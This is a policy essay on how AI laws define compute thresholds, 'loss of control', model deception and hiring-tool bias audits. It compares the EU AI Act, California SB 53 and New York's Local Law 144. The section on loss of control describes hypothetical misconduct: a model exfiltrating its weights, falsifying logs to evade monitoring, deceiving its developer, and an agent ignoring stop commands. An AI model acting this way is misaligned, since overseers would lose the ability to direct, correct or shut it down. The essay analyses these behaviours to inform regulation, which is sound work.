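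A developer can do this calculation before training starts, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this as one reason why the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. California requires an annual review of its definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell beforehand if the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria closely match what Sun and colleagues call administrable and provable. The term "floating-point operation" has also hardly changed meaning, since it refers to the same thing in a statute as in a data centre.

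### When the count stops tracking danger

The count measures how much work went into a model, and a less costly model can be just as capable. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computation set by the European threshold and less than a tenth of that used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has about 400 billion parameters. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks.

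Improvements in training methods widen the gap every year. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it falls to

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the computation needed to train a model with a given capability halves every *h* years, it drops to a tenth after about 3.3*h* years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes just over 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little more than two years, and a developer could then reproduce it without coming under any of the state laws.

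Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, or improve a model's answers by giving it more time to reason. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. The threshold can also be too broad, since a large model trained only on old novels might cross it without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

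European legislators planned for some of this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission should adjust the initial threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with tests of capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors it must consider, including the quality or size of the training data and the number of business users.

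The American laws have no backup to the compute threshold, so they do not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous it is. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation might then be needed. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. The final version instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature.

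A test of capability could not easily replace the count entirely. Nobody can run the test until training is well under way, and a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't know how to get the best out of the model. The EU counts first, then allows evidence of capability to override the count in either direction. This is therefore better than a fixed number alone, provided the Commission uses its power to designate models.

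### Models and the places people use them

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 didn't take into account whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the Act's concept of systemic risk. It argues that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety without connecting it to actual deployment, and assumes without demonstrating that a model's capabilities cause systemic risk. Regulators may then settle for technical compliance and overlook the institutions that determine whether harm occurs.

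The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly addresses this point. Signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build a model into and how much computing power it will have when it runs. They also commit to monitoring the model after release. The passage Khutsishvili quotes from the Act's preamble also mentions release strategies and access to tools.

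This includes the technical side of deployment but little of the institutional side. A provider can foresee that banks will connect its model to payment systems, but not which banks will check the payments. Those checks fall mostly under the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which don't cover every use.

A law that applied only after deployment would miss some of the dangers that most worry safety researchers. Before a model's release, thieves can steal it and its developer can use it internally for months. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their frameworks must also address the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight.

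### What counts as losing control

Providers that follow the Code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix to the Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable under criteria that the provider must set and justify.

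Researchers use "loss of control" for a wide range of events. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers both a model that quickly copies itself out of its developer's systems and a gradual process in which people lose influence over their society. In a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose a scale based on how severe the loss is and how long it lasts. It ranges from a deviation to a loss that nobody can reverse.

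There is no agreed way to tell when a model is approaching any of these outcomes. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. The House of Lords Library notes that experts also disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk.

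The American laws use "loss of control" without defining it. In all three states, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent ignores two instructions to stop and keeps cancelling urgent appointments for ten minutes, until an engineer revokes its password. The delay harms one patient. In the control-loop sense, the hospital lost control for ten minutes. A researcher who reserves the term for a lasting or irreversible loss would disagree, and the developer's lawyers would probably cite that narrower definition.

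California's legislators also narrowed the list of incidents before they passed SB 53. They were responding to the bill's opponents, according to a second analysis by the same Assembly committee, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025). The change is clearest for events that do little or no physical harm.

| Event outside a test | Reportable under the July 2025 draft? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
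| A model copies its weights to an outside server, and nobody is hurt | Yes | Only if another category applies, such as deceiving the developer |
| A model that nobody can stop destroys $20 million of property | Yes | Probably not |
| A model that nobody can stop injures one person | Yes | Yes |
| A model falsifies its logs to get around the developer's monitoring | Yes | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

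The first event is a clear example of what safety researchers fear, and the state would learn more from hearing about it early than after someone was hurt. The narrower list spares officials from reading a report about every suspicious log entry, but developers already have to sort those entries for their own purposes, and a short confidential report would take them little extra work.

The clause on deception is closer to the language of AI safety research than anything else in these statutes. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Because of the words "to subvert", an official may have to decide whether the model was pursuing a goal or had made a mistake. The model's written reasoning might show which, but only if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its actions.

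The clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Otherwise a developer would have to report every experiment that elicited the behaviour, which might discourage it from running them. But much of the public evidence that models can deceive people comes from such experiments. A developer that sees deception in one of these experiments doesn't have to report it as an incident, although the result may belong in the risk assessments that large developers must summarise publicly.

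California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours, as does Illinois. Both 72-hour deadlines can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. All three states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

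The ability to shut a model down became less prominent with each version. SB 1047 would have required developers to have it. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that they only disclose whether they had it. The enacted list of topics for a frontier AI framework doesn't mention shutdown, though a developer might include it when describing how it responds to incidents.

### Why statutes seldom mention alignment

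Researchers call an AI system aligned if its goals match what people intend. The word is common in voluntary documents. The Code's appendices list misalignment with human intent as a possible source of risk, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or stop them. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy hosted by the evaluator METR, uses the Code's four risk categories, including loss of control.

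Khutsishvili criticises the AI Act for not engaging with alignment, control or corrigibility. The criticism is true of the articles that create duties, but the preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". SB 53 uses the verb "align" for incentives and legal definitions, never for a model's goals.

Legislators had good reason to leave the word out. Nobody has a reliable test for a model's goals, and people disagree about whose intentions the goals should match. "Evading the control" of a developer is also vague, but it describes something a model does, which can leave traces in a log. The drawback is that a model with dangerous goals doesn't meet the description as long as it cooperates.

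Alignment may still acquire legal force through the companies. Since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, the Attorney General can enforce a company's promise in its framework to test every new model for misalignment. The company chooses the test, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Edelman described a similar process in American employment law.

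### Pledges of human control

In November 2026 the leaders of Britain, the United States and China discussed control of AI in much broader terms. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

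President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen the same month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026).

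So far, none of these pledges specifies who must have control, over which systems, or what that person must be able to do. An officer who approves each drone strike is "involved" in the decision. So is an officer who can only cancel a strike that software has already ordered, and arguably so is a general who approved the software a month earlier. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was more specific because it identified the decision, though it also had no means of verification.

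Britain's proposed compact could become more precise than the statements from Shenzhen, because a treaty can describe disclosure and independent checks. Its negotiators could borrow New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's yearly audit almost word for word. For "control", the Code's description (the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model) would help them more than any of the American statutes.

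## Did the changes of meaning weaken oversight?

Negotiators who argue over a word like "control" assume that its definition will affect what companies and governments do. Showing that a change of meaning weakened oversight would require evidence of a practice that the technical meaning would have covered but the legal wording did not. It would also require evidence that the wording caused the weaker oversight, because laws fail for other reasons too. For example, an employer whose software rejects far more women than men could escape consequences in at least four ways.

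| Cause | The employer's position | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | The law doesn't cover this kind of software | The meaning of a term |
| Exemption | The law covers the software but excuses this use or this employer | The list of exceptions |
| Postponement | The law doesn't apply yet | The date |
| Lack of enforcement | The employer is breaking the law, but nobody has checked | The agency's budget, staff or methods |

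A narrow definition changes a term's meaning, unlike an exemption, but the two are hard to tell apart when drafters write an exemption into the definition. One test is whether an engineer might draw the same line. Software still makes decisions when a bank uses it to catch fraud, so Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention is in effect an exemption. Whether a score that counts for 30% of a decision "materially influences" it, however, is a dispute about meaning.

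Nobody can yet apply this test to the AI Act's high-risk rules or Colorado's new act, because neither is in force. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, has applied since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have examined its effects.

### How New York defines a hiring tool

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under the rules summarised in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

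The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a person's judgement.

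Suppose a bank and a hotel buy the same software and let its score count for 40% of each hiring decision. The bank counts an interview for 35% and a work sample for 25%. The software has the largest weight, so the bank needs an audit. The hotel's only other criterion is an interview, which counts for 60%, so the hotel doesn't need an audit unless it lets the score overrule the interviewer. An engineer would say the software has the same influence on an applicant's total in both cases.

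The auditor has to compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, using this formula for tools that select candidates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure and sending the notices, although other discrimination laws still apply.

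### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job applicants could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

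The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations, only one of which clearly involves the definition.

| Possible explanation for a missing document | Cause it suggests |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | None |
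| The employer doesn't know about the law | Lack of enforcement, including publicity |
| The employer has decided that its tool is outside the law | Narrow definition, or a wrong reading that nobody has challenged |
| The employer is still looking or waiting for an auditor | A shortage of auditors in a new industry |
| The employer has an audit but is withholding it | Lack of enforcement |
| The employer sends its notice by email or post | None, since the law allows this |
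| The employer has put the document somewhere hard to find | Lack of enforcement |

When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. These replies are the most direct evidence that the definition mattered, but they are weak evidence because some of the 23 may not have used hiring software at all, and employers that chose to reply may differ from the rest. Another employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

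Several auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, but only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below it. The definition can't explain why clients withheld audits of tools that the law covers. A more likely reason is that a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

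Two other causes explain less. The city delayed the law twice before July 2023, which can't account for audits missing afterwards. An exception also lets auditors leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because tracking software doesn't necessarily score applicants and some of the companies may not have been hiring in New York City.

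### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that DCWP had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

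*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 32 companies in this review came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The difference between one problem and 17 therefore reflects how carefully officials read documents they already had. The review provides no information about employers that decided the law didn't cover them, which limits what it can show about the definition.

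DCWP blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It isn't clear that the law prevented such a process. Wright and colleagues say DCWP has no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement.

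DCWP has enforced other rules against companies that deal with job seekers. In a case about illegal advance fees, it obtained an order for one employment agency to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution. Someone who has paid a fee knows about it, but a rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and almost certainly doesn't know whether the score counted for more than the interview. DCWP relied on complaints, and the definition makes it harder for her to complain.

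### Definition or enforcement?

An invented example shows why it's hard to divide the blame between the two. Suppose 100 employers score applicants with software and haven't published an audit. The table shows how many DCWP would catch.

| | DCWP catches 1 in 10 covered employers | DCWP catches 8 in 10 covered employers |
|---|---|---|
| The definition covers 30 employers | 3 | 24 |
| The definition covers all 100 | 10 | 80 |

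The broader definition catches only seven more employers than the narrow one when enforcement is weak, but 56 more when it is strong. A narrow definition can therefore seem almost harmless when enforcement is weak.

In New York, the Comptroller's staff directly observed enforcement failures, but nobody has measured how many employers the definition leaves out. The evidence that poor enforcement weakened oversight is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the definition did. The definition probably contributed, but nobody knows how much.

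Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. If DCWP investigates employers while the definition stays the same, their defences could help show whether the problem was weak enforcement or the narrow definition. An employer that never commissioned an audit would be evidence of weak enforcement, while one that proves its software had slightly less weight than the interview would be evidence of a narrow definition. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

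Wright and colleagues would base the law on a system's purpose, so that it covered any software that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking. The bank and the hotel would then both need an audit. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses works similarly, although it has its own exemptions.

### A bias audit that can miss bias

"Bias audit" also has a narrower meaning in Local Law 144 than in research, and it's easier to show that the wording matters in this case. The law lets an employer pool its data with that of other employers that use the same vendor's model, which can hide a difference that an ordinary statistical check would reveal.

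| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Hotel | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 (men) |
| Pooled | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each employer's results fall well below four-fifths, but the pooled result is perfect. If the pooled audit met the city's requirements, neither better enforcement nor an earlier start date would reveal the difference. Because of its wording, the legal test here misses something that the technical test detects.

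Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that a Stanford study found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Gerchick and colleagues identify missing data as another problem. In their example, the ratio of 0.8 would fall to about 0.57 if the tool also rejected 40 more applicants who didn't state their sex and all 40 were women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

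None of this proves that Local Law 144 increased discrimination. The law doesn't prohibit a tool with a low ratio, so an accurate audit would have led only to disclosure. Wright and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the available data whether disclosure would have changed anyone's behaviour.

### Did the terms become paperwork?

Some critics think legislators reduced demanding ideas to documentation requirements. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that the EU presents the AI Act as protection for fundamental rights but relies mostly on risk plans, technical files and standards. He compares the Act's impact assessments with those in the GDPR. Under the GDPR, an organisation that can't reduce a high risk to people's rights has to consult a regulator before it processes their data. The AI Act requires only some deployers to assess a system's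 effect on fundamental rights. They file a summary in a database, and no regulator has to approve the assessment first.

Local Law 144 offers some support for this view. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool.

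But Gauci's example is a legal term being treated as a technical one. He objects that the AI Act handles "fundamental rights" with the methods of product safety, including the engineer's idea of an acceptable remaining risk. The Act may promise more than those methods can deliver, but that isn't a case of a technical term being weakened when it became law.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues give an example from Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for a journalist in 2023. Microsoft said the model became "confused" in long conversations and limited their length. The researchers argue that a statistical description would have drawn attention to other measures, such as software that detects unusual shifts in the output, but acknowledge they can't show that different words would have led to different decisions. Limiting a conversation's length makes sense under either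 description.

Some cases count against the paperwork argument. In SCHUFA and the Cigna case, judges did not accept that it was enough for a person to formally have the final say. Paperwork can also help reveal problems. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems by reading documents that Local Law 144 required. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to have an effect by making employers pause, measure their results and consider whether they need the software.

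### When courts and agencies supply the meaning

SCHUFA also supports the view that vagueness is an advantage. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the Civil Rights Act's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, still works for AI, even though Congress passed the Act in 1964, before machines scored CVs. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Several federal agencies also affirmed that existing law applies to automated systems in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024).

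General laws can cover people and companies that a more precise law leaves out. Bramwell (2026), in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, reports on a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies hiring software. The plaintiffs claim that its AI tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. Audits under New York's Local Law 144 don't examine age or disability, and the law's duties fall on employers, not suppliers. If the plaintiffs win, general discrimination law will have held a supplier liable, which Local Law 144 can't do.

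An agency that can strengthen a vague term can also weaken it. DCWP weakened "substantially assist" by interpreting it to exclude a score that counts for 40% of a decision if the interview counts for 60%. In their interim draft, Colorado's officials chose the narrower of two readings of a trivial factor. The Justice Department has accused the EEOC of violating civil rights law with guidelines that it said pressured employers to take race into account, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. Both agencies had joined in the 2024 statement.

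In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general respond to federal efforts to limit discrimination law. They maintain that the President and federal agencies can't rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect remain unlawful. If they are right, a vague statute remains in force even if agencies withdraw the guidance that explains it.

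Vague terms are most useful for oversight when the people a law protects can take a dispute to court. OQ's complaint about a refused loan led to the SCHUFA ruling. Local Law 144 doesn't let applicants sue employers for violating it, so judges have much less opportunity to broaden DCWP's definition.

### Lobbying and the choice of words

Another explanation is that legislators understood the technical terms and weakened them under pressure. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had shaped Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool, and that linked lobbying to the law's lack of attention to age, disability and pregnancy. California is a clearer example. A draft of SB 53 had a technically sound description of a model copying itself to an outside server, but legislators dropped the general duty to report such copying after opponents objected.

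Politicians can also weaken oversight without changing a definition. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) attributes the proposed delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules to pressure from the United States and competition from China. The law firm Kennedys concludes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the Commission's proposal changed timing and procedure but not the risk categories or the main duties. The final Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Colorado legislators repealed the duty to prevent discrimination.

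Some delays have causes other than lobbying. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli puts much of the blame on member states that hadn't set up their enforcement authorities. She notes that companies can comply without harmonised standards, but the Act needs authorities to enforce it. Lobbying also failed in Colorado, where the Attorney General kept AI out of human reviews despite the US Chamber of Commerce's objections.

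Lobbying can also work through changes of meaning. A lobbyist who openly asked New York to exempt most hiring software would probably have met strong opposition. It's easier to ask for a clarification of "substantially assist", which few people outside the industry will read. Even if politics caused the change in such a case, the new definition would still determine which employers escaped the law.

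### Whether the duties were worth keeping

A narrower definition does little harm if the duty it limits wasn't worth having. Vera Lúcia Raposo's criticisms of the AI Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026) could support this argument. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She also doubts that one standard can suit every sector. Few organisations are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. Uncertain rules also favour companies that can afford enough lawyers to interpret them.

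Raposo complains that the Omnibus mostly moved deadlines and left the Act's design problems in place. She doesn't claim that narrowing the Act did little harm. But if she is right about the burden of complying, someone could argue that exempting companies spares them a great deal and does the public little harm.

The evidence from New York partly supports this. If a bias audit can miss a large difference between men and women, it is a rather poor check, and the definition did less harm by letting some employers avoid it. Experiments on human oversight also support this for some duties, since a reviewer who follows wrong advice adds cost without much protection.

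New York City's Local Law 144 requires only an annual audit, a published summary and a notice, which is much less than the AI Act requires. Some employers paid for the audit and then kept it secret, which suggests that they worried more about the result than about the cost. The city could improve the audit by requiring separate results for each employer, and the vendor may already have the data.

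Raposo gives no figures for what the AI Act costs companies or how much harm it would prevent. She praises one of the Omnibus's additions, the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, because it addresses a specific and demonstrable problem. She therefore objects to how the EU designed many of the rules, and a legislature could address that objection by rewriting a duty instead of narrowing who has to comply.

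Most of the criticised duties have produced no results to compare with their costs. The AI Act's high-risk requirements on risk management, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and robustness don't apply yet, so no authority has enforced them. The same is true of the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers and of the rights assessment that Gauci criticises. The ban that Raposo praises has only just begun to apply.

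The postponement of the high-risk duties is enough to explain why they have protected nobody so far. No careless employer has yet been excused because of the wording of Article 14, and no provider of a fragile system has yet avoided a fine because Article 15 uses the vague word "appropriate". Even the narrower definition of "safety component" hasn't released any manufacturer from a duty already in force.
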